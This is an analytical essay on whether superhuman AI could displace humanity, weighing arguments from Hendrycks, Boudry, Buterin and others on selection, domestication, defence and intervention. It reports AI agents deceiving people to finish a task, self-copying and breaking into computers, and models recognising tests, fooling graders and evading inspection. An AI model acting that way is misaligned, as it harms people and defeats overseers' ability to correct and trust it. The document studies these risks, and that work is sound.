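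An important weakness of the calculation is that nobody picks an AI's goals at random. Developers try to train systems to stay within limits and stop when told to, though that training may not hold. Seeking power is also risky and takes time and resources. An agent that tried to take over an airline in order to book a flight would probably fail to book it in time. Carlsmith himself distinguishes bad aims from power-seeking. An AI that runs an electrical grid might wrongly cut off one town during storms without trying to gain power or prevent people from correcting it. The hide-and-seek agents played a simple game whose designers did not try to discourage them from controlling objects.

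Instrumental convergence is most worrying for systems with large, long-term goals. In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo gives two reasons to expect such goals. Training often rewards systems for pursuing goals persistently, and a goal learned on small tasks will sometimes grow in scope when the system has more room to act. He expects these goals to conflict by default with what people want, because human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Competition may add to the problem if systems that gather resources displace those that don't.

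The Claude agent in the UK evaluation offers some support for this. According to Christiano, the agent deceived people because they were in the way of its task, without needing a general wish for power. But the task was small, and the agent might have had no reason to continue after finishing it. No public evidence shows an AI system trying to take over a country.

### Whether dependence on people would protect them

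AI systems need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and people run the power stations and factories that supply them. This seems to give people the power to stop AI systems. An AI that killed the people who run its power stations would soon stop running, however intelligent it was.

Workers have gained power before by withholding work that others depended on. In early 1974 a miners' dispute left Britain so short of coal for its power stations that the government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election over who governed the country, and lost office. But the miners knew who they were opposing, had a union to organise them, and agreed on what they wanted. Humans depend completely on wheat, but wheat has no power over them because it can't refuse to grow. People could refuse to maintain a data centre, but only if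 they realised they needed to and enough of them did it together.

Butterick expects an AI that dominated people to use them for physical work, such as maintaining the power grid, because people are plentiful and online systems can easily manipulate them. It might keep them cooperative by giving them things they like. He doubts that it would need superhuman intelligence, and thinks it might even be "brutally stupid", harming people without intention, as a tornado does. A program without aims would not count as an apex species, but Butterick's argument about labour also applies to a program that has them.

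The Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire is a rough precedent. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, far too few to conquer the empire. Two years later he took its capital with the help of tens of thousands of local allies, many from peoples with their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Smallpox had also killed a great many of the defenders. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, and they depended on their allies even for food. Many of those allies expected to gain from the war and didn't foresee that Spain would end up ruling them as well. In Christiano's scenario, El Diario de Sonora reports, an AI could take over a company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, growing more powerful at each step.

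Dependence on people is better protection against extinction than against a loss of control. An AI that still needed human workers would have a strong reason to keep them alive, but it could still make all the important decisions. The protection would also weaken as robots took over the work. Replacing people entirely would require machines that could mine metals, make chips, repair power lines and build more machines, which is much harder than writing software. AI might therefore rely on people for years, but the delay would help only if people used that time to intervene in its development.

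### What chimpanzees never got to decide

Carlsmith's most important objection to the comparison with other species is that chimpanzees did nothing deliberate to steer human evolution, such as choosing early humans' traits or testing them for aggression. People can do both with AI. They choose the training data and what to reward, decide which tools and computers a system can use, and can refuse to release it. Gorillas had no part in designing humans, so the gorilla problem offers little evidence about what happens when the weaker side designs the stronger one.

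The difference also affects the rival's goals. BetaKit reported Hinton's view that people must convince AI that it is their mother. A baby gets a great deal from a far more capable adult because evolution gave parents a powerful urge to look after their children. Chimpanzees had no way to give early humans such an urge towards them, but AI developers can at least try to build something like it.

Carlsmith acknowledges that steering the process doesn't guarantee the result, and he finds the analogy between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". Natural selection favoured traits that helped people leave descendants, and it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. Training likewise rewards what a system does, and the system may learn aims that earned high scores in training but lead to different behaviour later. Unlike natural selection, engineers can look ahead, test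 a model before release and retrain it. But Christiano told reporters that "We are not very good at directing the AI systems we create", and in his third lecture he warned that systems can recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour.

Designers can also lose control of what they create if it escapes. In 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought African honeybees to Brazil, hoping to breed bees that would make more honey in the tropics. The next year 26 swarms escaped. Their aggressive descendants spread through much of South and Central America and reached Texas in 1990. Kerr had far more influence over his bees than any chimpanzee had over human evolution, but it depended on keeping the bees in their hives.

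These examples suggest that greater intelligence sometimes brings dominance, but not always. People may therefore need to intervene to stay in charge, and they have useful options besides never building a more intelligent AI. A very capable AI could gain power over people, but whether it would try and whether it could succeed depend partly on the aims, tools and access that people give it beforehand. Two equally capable AI systems could therefore leave humans in very different positions. Christiano hopes that the real chance of a takeover is much lower than 50%, because he doesn't expect developers to build AI in the fastest way they can.

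In his objection, Carlsmith treats humans as a single designer. In practice, a few competing companies make most of the choices about frontier models, and almost everyone else has about as little influence over their design as chimpanzees had over human evolution.

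## Whether competition would select AIs that displace humans

Competition also constrains the companies that design frontier models, because customers keep the models that work best for them and drop the rest. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that this process is a form of natural selection, and that it will tend to spread AIs that look after themselves at people's expense. Instrumental convergence depends on an AI having goals for which power would be useful, whereas on Hendrycks's account, AIs that happen to gain influence or resist removal would become common because more of them stay in use. One careful developer couldn't prevent this, because less careful developers would build AIs that outcompeted the safe ones.

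### Lewontin's three conditions

Natural selection doesn't need genes. Darwin worked out the theory long before anyone knew what DNA did, and biologists have since stated it in a form that leaves biology out. The best-known version comes from the American geneticist Richard Lewontin, who in 1970 gave three conditions for selection to act on a population:

1. **Variation:** its members differ from each other.
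2. **Inheritance:** new members tend to resemble the earlier ones they came from.
3. **Differing success:** some variants spread more than others.

Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all three conditions for natural selection. Many different models exist, and customers adapt them to different jobs. Developers often make a new model by training an old one further, and even when they start from scratch, they reuse code, data and training methods that worked before. Some models run on far more chips than others.

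But Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Web browsers, Hendrycks's own example, meet them. Internet Explorer was slow and insecure, so people stopped using it, and Microsoft's replacement runs on the same technology as Google Chrome. Selection made browsers faster and safer but didn't make them resist their users. The conditions therefore show that selection will change AI, but not in what direction.

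### Why selection might favour selfishness

Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AIs, and by selfishness he means behaviour that spreads an organism or an AI at the expense of others. This behaviour doesn't require bad intentions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. The lions aren't trying to spread their genes, but a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon die out.

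Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also commit profitable crimes when it expects to go undetected. Its owner earns more, so competitors copy its approach. Or suppose a company can easily switch off one AI, but has built another so deeply into its daily work that removing it would be inconvenient. When the company next cuts costs, it is more likely to keep the second AI.

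People would help AIs displace them by handing over control. Hendrycks imagines a company that checks its AI's work carefully at first, finds nothing wrong for months, and drops the checks to save money. Later it gives the AI vaguer goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Competitors that refuse to do the same fall behind.

Evolution also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that it would extend to humans. Animals often help those who can return the favour, and people would have little to offer a far more capable AI, just as ravens have little to offer people. Animals also help their relatives, and a gene for this spreads when rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative, and c is the loss to the helper. Two copies of the same model are as closely related as possible, while humans and AIs aren't related at all. If this kind of selection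 affected AIs, it would make them favour each other.

But Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" very broadly. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, the mechanical loom was selfish too. When a manager chooses an AI over a worker, the AI spreads and the worker loses a job, but the manager is still in charge. For AI to become the apex species, selection would have to favour AIs that managers couldn't remove.

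### An example with two kinds of AI

Small differences in success can have large effects. Suppose that deferential AIs leave important decisions to people and are easy to switch off, while self-serving ones hide their mistakes and make themselves awkward to remove. At the start there are 99 deferential AIs for every self-serving one. The deferential AIs multiply by 1.2 a month and the self-serving ones by 1.5. (These numbers are invented.) After t months, the number of self-serving AIs for each deferential one is:

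(1/99) × (1.5/1.2)ᵗ = 1.25ᵗ/99

This equals 1 when t = ln 99 / ln 1.25 ≈ 20.6, so the two kinds are equally numerous after about 21 months. After three years, 97% of all AIs are self-serving. This can happen without anyone wanting it, and while the number of deferential AIs is still growing. After 21 months, there are 46 times as many of them as at the start. But if a chip shortage stopped the total from growing, the same difference in success would make the deferential AIs disappear.

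Hendrycks bases his case on the Price equation, which describes how any trait changes in any population:

change in the average trait = cov(w, z)/w̄ + mean(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is an AI's score on the trait, w is the number of AIs it leaves a month later (counting itself if it is still running), and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the difference between its score and the average score of the AIs it leaves. The first term is selection, and it is positive when higher-scoring AIs multiply faster. The second is change from one version to the next. If a self-serving AI scores 1, a deferential one scores 0, and all copies are exact, only the first term matters. The self-serving share then rises by a quarter of a percentage point in the first month, but by more than five points in a month once the two kinds are equally common. After six months it is still under 4%, so the problem would be easy to overlook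 early on.

People can act on either term. If inspectors find and remove a fifth of the self-serving AIs each month, those AIs multiply by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, the same as the others, and their share stays at 1%. A law that made owners pay for the harm their AIs cause would have the same effect if it slowed the spread of self-serving AIs to that rate. Retraining acts on the second term. If developers turned a fifth of the self-serving AIs into deferential ones each month, the self-serving share would slowly fall.

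In this example, people intervene by changing which AIs do well. They don't have to stop AI, or even catch most of the bad systems. But they do have to be able to tell the self-serving AIs from the others, because removing a fifth of all AIs at random would leave the self-serving ones with the same advantage as before.

### AI as a domesticated species

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think Hendrycks conflates two meanings of natural selection. The broad meaning covers any process in which some variants spread more than others, while the narrow one covers only blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants spread. Only blind selection has a strong record of producing selfish creatures. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, since they vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have. But breeders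 have influenced which animals reproduce for thousands of years. People have often killed dogs that attacked humans, or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient.

Boudry and Friederich argue that whether competition would select AIs that displace humans depends on who controls the AIs' reproduction. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 didn't produce it by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Engineers also borrow ideas from other companies and sometimes redesign a system completely, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes that parents pass to their offspring.

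Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking where goals come from. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water because it descends from animals that kept themselves alive. An AI's ancestors didn't have to keep themselves alive. If the electricity failed, Heylighen writes, an AI would stop, and the data centre's staff would have to deal with the failure. People select AI for its usefulness to them, so he expects it to be submissive.

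This may underestimate agents, which can act on the computers they run on. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers through security flaws and made unauthorised copies there. They add that this behaviour did not come from evolution. The experiments don't show that AIs have an animal's drive to survive, but an AI can evidently do some of what such a drive would lead it to do without millions of years of natural selection.

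Domestication doesn't guarantee safety either. People bred some dogs to fight, and Boudry and Friederich point out that an army could likewise breed AIs to be as lethal as possible. Those AIs would be domesticated, because people would decide which ones to copy. They could kill a great many people, but they would not become the apex species as long as the army could still switch them off.

Müller and his colleagues raised a different problem in their original paper, published in *PNAS* in April 2026. People breed animals for things like fur and milk, which have little effect on how easy the animals are to control. But they breed AI for cognitive ability, and humans can control other species because of their own advantage in cognitive ability. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that programmers have made chess computers better for decades without making them any harder to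 control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so the example is less reassuring about agents that write software and use the internet.

Competition between companies might also favour safety. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete fiercely and flying has become much safer. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, legal settlements over Pan Am's poor security helped drive it into bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, though early critics had expected competition to lower its safety standards.

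Hendrycks thinks the history of AI has gone the other way. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers then moved to systems that learn for themselves because these performed better, even though they were harder to understand. The aviation comparison is also weak because airline passengers are on the plane, so they have a strong reason to care whether it crashes. A company that uses a reckless AI may keep the profits while strangers suffer the damage. Strict regulation and liability can correct this, as they did in nuclear power. But Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, because people use it for so many things and engineers don't fully understand how it works.

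### Pleasing and deceiving the graders

Breeders can select only for traits they can detect. Hendrycks observes that when people reward a model for telling the truth, they are rewarding it for saying what they believe to be true. A model that knows more than its graders may therefore score better by repeating their mistakes. He also tells of a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. It rescued more children, until people realised that it was pushing them in. The story may be exaggerated, but it illustrates how even a domesticated animal can learn to cause harm for a reward.

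Heylighen sees AI's eagerness to please as evidence for his position, since a sycophantic model is the opposite of a dominant one. He thinks the danger lies in chatbots that agree with people who are losing touch with reality. Some users have developed psychosis or killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged their thinking. These harms are serious, but they don't involve an AI trying to gain power.

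Deception is harder to reconcile with domestication, because an AI that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an AI that was already selfish would want to do this, so the pretence can't explain how it became selfish. They add that for deception to be Darwinian, each generation of AIs would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers managing to stop it.

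In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that today's models don't really deceive anyone. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but the genes for those wings spread because the mimicry works. A model already in use gains nothing from fooling people, and Boudry thinks its lies merely imitate text that humans wrote.

Heylighen's reply works better for models in use than for models in training. In reinforcement learning, the training program strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, including behaviour that fooled the grader. Heylighen himself calls this a more efficient form of the trial and error behind evolution. A model can therefore learn to mislead its graders without first being selfish. But learning how to get high scores is very different from wanting to rule. The more immediate problem is that people can no longer use the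 model's scores to predict what it will do elsewhere.

Müller and colleagues also point out that people increasingly have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, because they can't read the systems' internal mechanisms, and that behavioural tests can miss rare disasters. If a model fails badly once in every 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of finding no failures. At a million uses a day, the same model would fail badly about 100 times daily.

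Boudry answers that breeders always worked this way, since they knew nothing of genetics and chose the animals they liked. This sometimes went wrong, and he and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous. Testing a potato doesn't change how poisonous it is, but an AI may recognise a test and behave differently, as Christiano has warned.

Imperfect inspection can also select for AIs that are good at passing it. In a passage of the *PNAS* paper that Boudry quotes, Müller and his coauthors compare this to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. In the two-population example, suppose that 1% of the self-serving AIs can always get past the inspectors and pass this ability to their copies. These AIs start as one in 10,000 of all AIs and have a growth rate of 1.5, while the inspectors hold all the others to 1.2.

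| Months | Self-serving share with no inspection | With a fifth removed each month | With a fifth removed, but 1% able to evade inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 12 | 13% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 24 | 68% | 1% | 3% |
| 36 | 97% | 1% | 24% |
| 48 | 99.8% | 1% | 82% |

Inspection still gives people more time. The evasive AIs take about 41 months to equal all the others, compared with 21 months for self-serving AIs when nobody inspects. People could use the extra time to improve their tests, but for most of the first two years the inspectors would appear to have solved the problem.

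This makes it hard to settle the dispute with test results. Boudry cites a post by Will Rinehart, who found that models have scored better on alignment tests as companies competed, and calls this "domestication working as advertised". He may be right, but scores would also rise if models were getting better at passing the tests without becoming better aligned, so people need evidence that doesn't depend on how models behave when tested.

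### AIs that reproduce on their own

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become selfish and dangerous if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computers and money. Domestic animals similarly go feral when they escape and begin choosing their own mates. A small version of such competition already exists in Tierra, a simulated world where simple programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites of the parasites, though the programs could not leave the simulation.

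Müller and his coauthors distinguish "breeder" settings, where people set the selection criteria and control copying, from "ecosystem" settings, where nobody does. They think open-weight models already look more like an ecosystem, because anyone can copy and alter them, and some users will select for engagement or for the ability to attack computers. Boudry disagrees and sees only a large number of breeders. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the many breeds of dog, and he thinks such variety makes it less likely that AIs will all turn out selfish and domineering.

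They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that do well. Müller and his coauthors see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that humans wrote the coding tests used to select those versions, so humans still determine what counts as success. He is right about what the system selects for today, but the machine also improves its ability to modify itself, and people might find it harder to control how that ability is used.

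Boudry thinks AIs will probably go feral at some point, and that people would struggle to eradicate them. He doesn't expect this to end the world, because computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a true catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He concedes an important exception, since early humans drove several species of large animal to extinction. He attributes this to the gap in intelligence between a species with technology and its prey, which is the same gap that people worried about AI have in mind. But he argues that feral AIs would also have to compete with domesticated AIs working for humans. This would protect people only if the domesticated AIs were as loyal as they seemed.

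Boudry disagrees with Müller and his coauthors on other points but endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators would first need a measurable way to tell when a system can evolve enough to need such controls.

### Whether humans should welcome their successors

Some people in AI don't think humans should try to remain the dominant species. Hendrycks quotes Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that humans "will not remain the crown of creation". Schmidhuber accepts this because people can see themselves as a small part of a grander process that takes the universe from lower to higher complexity. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has described the development of superhuman AI as "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad".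 The physicist Max Tegmark recalls that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued for letting digital minds go free, as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

Hendrycks finds these views alarming, and replies that evolution need not produce good results. People evolved an appetite for sugar and fat that harms them where food is plentiful, and a tendency to favour their own kin that feeds racism. Evolution doesn't necessarily benefit the species that evolve either, since animals have spent millions of years developing claws and shells against each other, often without ending up any better off. AIs shaped by the same pressures might spend their existence fighting one another, and would suffer from it if they were capable of suffering.

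His reply refutes the argument that AI succession would be good because it is natural, but it doesn't address the view that AIs could be wiser or happier than people, and that their lives would matter just as much. One reason for that hope is that humans have gradually extended their moral concern from their own tribe to other nations and races, so a more intelligent AI might extend it further. Hendrycks says this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans when AIs apply them, and AIs that know them also act on them. Even a sincerely moral AI might conclude that humans use too much space and energy, and that replacing them with digital minds would create more happiness.

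Hendrycks also argues that even enthusiasts who want intelligence to spread across the universe have reason to accept a slower start. Each year of delay might lose a few galaxies, which is tiny compared with the risk of ruining the whole future by rushing. Boudry and Friederich doubt that natural selection would shape such a future. They see no reason why superintelligent AIs would leave their development to blind trial and error when they could plan it. In that case, what the successors became would depend heavily on the aims of the first AIs able to design their own replacements, and humans would have helped choose those aims.

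## What human intervention requires

People could intervene by choosing the aims of the first very powerful AIs. They could also delay building such systems or refuse to build them.

### Stopping, slowing and steering

Stopping means ending an activity, either for good or until some condition is met, as a ban on superintelligence would. Slowing delays the same results without ending the activity. For example, a cap on how many chips companies can add each year would slow AI down. Steering changes what people build, the order they build it in, or who controls it. Funding AI whose reasoning people can read would steer development.

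A stop is hard to sustain because one group that carries on can undo it. A slowdown can still work if some groups cheat, but it only delays development, so its value depends on what people do with the extra time. Steering doesn't require everyone to take part, but a company that builds an obedient AI doesn't make its rival's AI obedient.

Many plans combine buying time with steering AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040. The group would buy time by slowing research, and steer development by making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

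Buterin used a popular internet picture of a boy at a fork in the road to explain to 80,000 Hours why he prefers steering. One branch leads to a bright castle, and the other to a dark one under a thunderstorm. Buterin added a bear behind the boy, so the boy can't stay where he is and has to pick a branch.

### Buterin's d/acc

The "acc" in Buterin's d/acc programme stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) says the technologies people speed up should help defenders more than attackers and shouldn't depend on giving more power to a central authority. His examples include air filters, vaccines that any modern hospital could make from published instructions, and software with a mathematical proof that it does what it should.

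The two requirements support each other. People can safely leave power spread out when defence is easy, as in his example of Switzerland. If attack is easy, they either live in constant danger or submit to a protector who may never give up power.

He applied the idea to an AI takeover in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030 and then kills them. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argues that such a clean victory is unlikely if people also use advanced technology to defend themselves. He suggests that better air could cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, prompt warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5:

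4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

An outbreak dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. In a population without immunity, a measles case infects roughly 12 to 18 people, so dividing that number by 18 would bring it to one or below. But Buterin estimates that the combined measures would cut transmission by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20, and at a factor of 10 each measles case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 people. Multiplying the measures' effects also assumes that people in badly ventilated buildings are as likely as anyone else to stay home when warned.

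His argument doesn't require perfect defences, because an AI that already holds a strong position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. It does require three other things: the AI doesn't control all the local bodies in charge of physical security, it can't hack everyone's defences at once, and it hasn't persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves. He is optimistic about defending against hacking, because developers with a very good bug-finding AI could fix their software before releasing it. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have their own AIs to warn them about manipulation.

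Critics of Buterin's 2023 essay argued that the defences it proposed might take decades to build while superintelligence might take a few years, so people must also "slow down the bad". He found this the most compelling criticism and responded with two proposals. The first is legal liability, mainly for people who use AI but also for the companies that build it or offer it as a service. He would consider extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe, which would give laboratories a strong reason to secure their machines. The second, if liability isn't enough, is to give governments the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. He calls both measures stopgaps, because he expects a laptop to do within about five years what only a supercomputer can do now. He also thinks that militaries are the most likely source of a disaster,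 and that governments would by default exempt them from safety rules.

Buterin has since moved further towards slowing AI development. In March 2026 he still preferred this emergency brake to an immediate halt on data centres, according to *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (Basu, 2026). By November he was saying that a slowdown in the growth of computing power "seems quite net good", as quoted in *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026). He expected better algorithms to let today's data centres do in four years what bigger ones could do in two, and he wanted people to use the extra time to strengthen their defences.

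### Whether defence would keep up

It is often unclear which technologies are defensive. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes advanced AI as generally neutral between attack and defence. For example, an AI that finds software bugs protects a program if the developer uses it first and endangers the program if an attacker does. Nielsen notes that even a vaccine can kill people if one group withholds it from another.

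Nielsen also asks who would pay for safety. Safety benefits people who haven't bought it, so markets supply too little of it. He points out that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin has proposed new ways of funding such work. In one, jurors compare two projects at a time, and AI models extend their judgments to thousands of projects.

Defenders may have to succeed in every domain at once. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an AI that wins in a single domain could break the whole defence, and it can ignore laws that the defenders have to obey. If defences against hacking, disease and persuasion each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all three would hold only 73% of the time.

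A deeper problem is that AIs would probably design the defences. In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), the AI researcher Abram Demski points out that if the best AIs were all working together against humans, they could produce poor versions of any technology that threatened their plans. Tom Davidson, another researcher, suggests that a company could ask human experts to list promising defences and see what its AI had left out. Kokotajlo doubts that this would settle anything, because the AI could run many impressive defensive projects except the ones that would stop it, and the few employees who suspected it couldn't convince the rest.

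Buterin agrees that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, and he therefore wants several groups to stay close to the frontier. Whether they can depends on how AI improves. He told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. For example, suppose that each AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability. An AI that starts at x₀ then reaches this level at time t, where k sets the speed:

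x(t) = x₀ / (1 − k x₀ t)

If one AI starts at 1 and another at 1.1, the second is at about 9 when the first reaches 5, and at 110 when the first reaches 10. No real AI will follow this formula for long, but it shows how quickly a balance of power could disappear if AIs speed up their own development.

Kokotajlo fears that in such a period even a six-month lead would be too much. Davidson is less worried, because an AI would need years to build the factories and other physical infrastructure for a takeover. They disagree partly about whether the AI would need its own factories or could use people's.

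Nielsen also worries about what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies that could destroy civilisation and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. If such recipes exist, he thinks the only sensible protection may be for nobody to discover them, and d/acc includes no method for preventing their discovery.

Despite these objections, defences such as air filters and secure software would help against human criminals and weaker AIs, whatever happens with superintelligence. Against the most capable AI in the world, they would depend on people having other AIs that they could trust and that were nearly as capable.

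### Four conditions

Any intervention, whether it stops, slows or steers AI, has to meet four conditions:

1. People notice the problem.
2. Those who are able to act agree to do so.
3. A lever exists, meaning something people can control that changes how AI develops or behaves.
4. The effect lasts despite opposition from rival countries, companies or the AI itself.

An intervention can fail on any one of these requirements even if it meets the other three. A hidden fault in an AI might be easy to repair, but someone has to find it first. The employees in Kokotajlo's example have noticed something and could switch the AI off, but can't agree that they should. Australians have long agreed that the cane toad, which they introduced in 1935, is a pest, but they have no way to remove it from the continent. The United States noticed the harm alcohol did, agreed to ban it, and had police to enforce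 the ban from 1920, but so many people kept drinking that it repealed the ban in 1933.

The chance of success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(notice) × P(agree) × P(lever) × P(lasts)

Each term is the chance of meeting that condition given that people have met the ones before it. If all four chances are 80%, the overall chance is 41%. If three are 90% and the last is 20%, the overall chance is about 15%. Raising one of the 90% chances to certainty would then add less than two percentage points, whereas raising the 20% to 40% would double the total. Better monitoring, for instance, does little good if governments have no means of acting on what it finds.

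Defences that people install in advance can avoid part of this problem. An air filter removes a virus even if nobody has noticed it or called an emergency meeting. This is an advantage of d/acc, although people still have to agree to buy the filters.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The conditions are hard to meet at the same time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge observed that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could have planned for fewer cars at little cost, but hardly anyone foresaw smog and traffic jams. By 1950 the problems were obvious, but millions of people had bought homes they could reach only by car.

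Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies they could easily correct and to keep alternatives available, because he didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. A hospital could apply his advice to AI by making sure its staff can still work without it. Buterin's emergency brake is based on similar reasoning, since having it ready would do developers little harm until someone used it.

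The first half of the dilemma applies less well to AI than to cars, because people have been predicting machine rule since Butler's letter of 1863. But a predicted harm is easier to dispute than one that has already happened, and companies have strong reasons to dispute this prediction. Even actual harm may not be enough to make governments intervene. Replying to Buterin, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, noted that governments did not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous after Covid-19, though some scientists suspect that such research caused the pandemic.

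AI may be harder to give up than cars. Cars are hard to give up because people need them, but an AI with goals of its own might also try to stop people from giving it up.

### Whether technology follows its own course

Some people think interventions mostly fail because technology develops in its own way whatever people choose, a view called technological determinism. Inventions that several people make separately at about the same time are evidence for it. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, and in 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. If one AI company stopped, another might soon build the same technology.

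People don't use everything they discover. Nielsen lists asbestos, the pesticide DDT and other technologies that people abandoned or restricted, even though some supported very profitable industries. From the 1950s to the 1970s the US government studied digging canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, but nobody dug the canals, even though the bombs worked. Nielsen also thinks that anyone who justifies building superintelligence by saying that China will otherwise build it first has already given up a good deal of agency.

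Buterin takes a middle position. He thinks restraint can't last forever in a free world, because whoever finds a deniable way to cheat gets ahead, but he accepts that limits on the spread of nuclear weapons have worked so far. Determinism is most convincing as a claim that someone will eventually make a useful discovery, and much weaker as a claim about when that will happen or what safeguards will exist by then. A slowdown or a change of direction would affect the timing and the safeguards.

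### The point of no return

Delay helps only while people can still act. A point of no return is the time after which no available human act would restore human control. An act is not available if it requires people to agree within an hour on something that would take them a year to agree on.

An intervention therefore has to fit into the time that remains:

time to notice + time to agree + time to take effect < time left

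People could start well before the deadline and still miss it.

Humans might not know when they had lost the ability to shut an AI down, because there might be no dramatic event to mark the change. An AI that could refuse an order might go on obeying for years because it was waiting, or because it had no reason to refuse.

The passenger pigeon is a possible parallel. Billions lived in North America in the early 19th century, and hunters were still killing them in huge numbers in the 1870s. The last one died in a zoo in 1914. The species may have been beyond saving while many thousands of birds were still alive, because it seems to have bred successfully only in very large flocks. Biologists still don't know what year its extinction became certain.

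People may act too late if they wait for proof that humans are losing control, or give up while they could still act because they wrongly believe the time has passed. Drills would help with both mistakes. A company that regularly switches off its AI and runs without it learns whether it can do so, though an AI that expected a drill might behave differently in a real emergency.

### Five past attempts

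In 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that someone might accidentally create a dangerous germ. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter precautions for riskier work. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health turned the rules into formal guidelines and could withhold funding from scientists who broke them.

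The biologists noticed a possible problem before it had hurt anyone, which shows that the Collingridge dilemma isn't absolute. But their case was not a hard test of the fourth condition. The experiments proved safer than many had feared, and officials relaxed the rules within a few years. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and most relied on public money. Frontier AI companies are private and would lose a great deal of revenue by waiting.

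In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol. They first agreed to halve production of the main CFCs and later to end it. Restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty gave those countries a reason to join, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change.

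The control of CFCs meets all four conditions. When scientists noticed in 2018 that someone was again releasing a banned CFC, they traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. But 13 years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the treaty limiting them, and the ozone layer is still recovering. The delay was tolerable because the damage built up slowly and would heal once emissions stopped. A few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas nobody has a substitute that does everything frontier AI does. AI might also learn to evade monitoring, which a gas cannot do.

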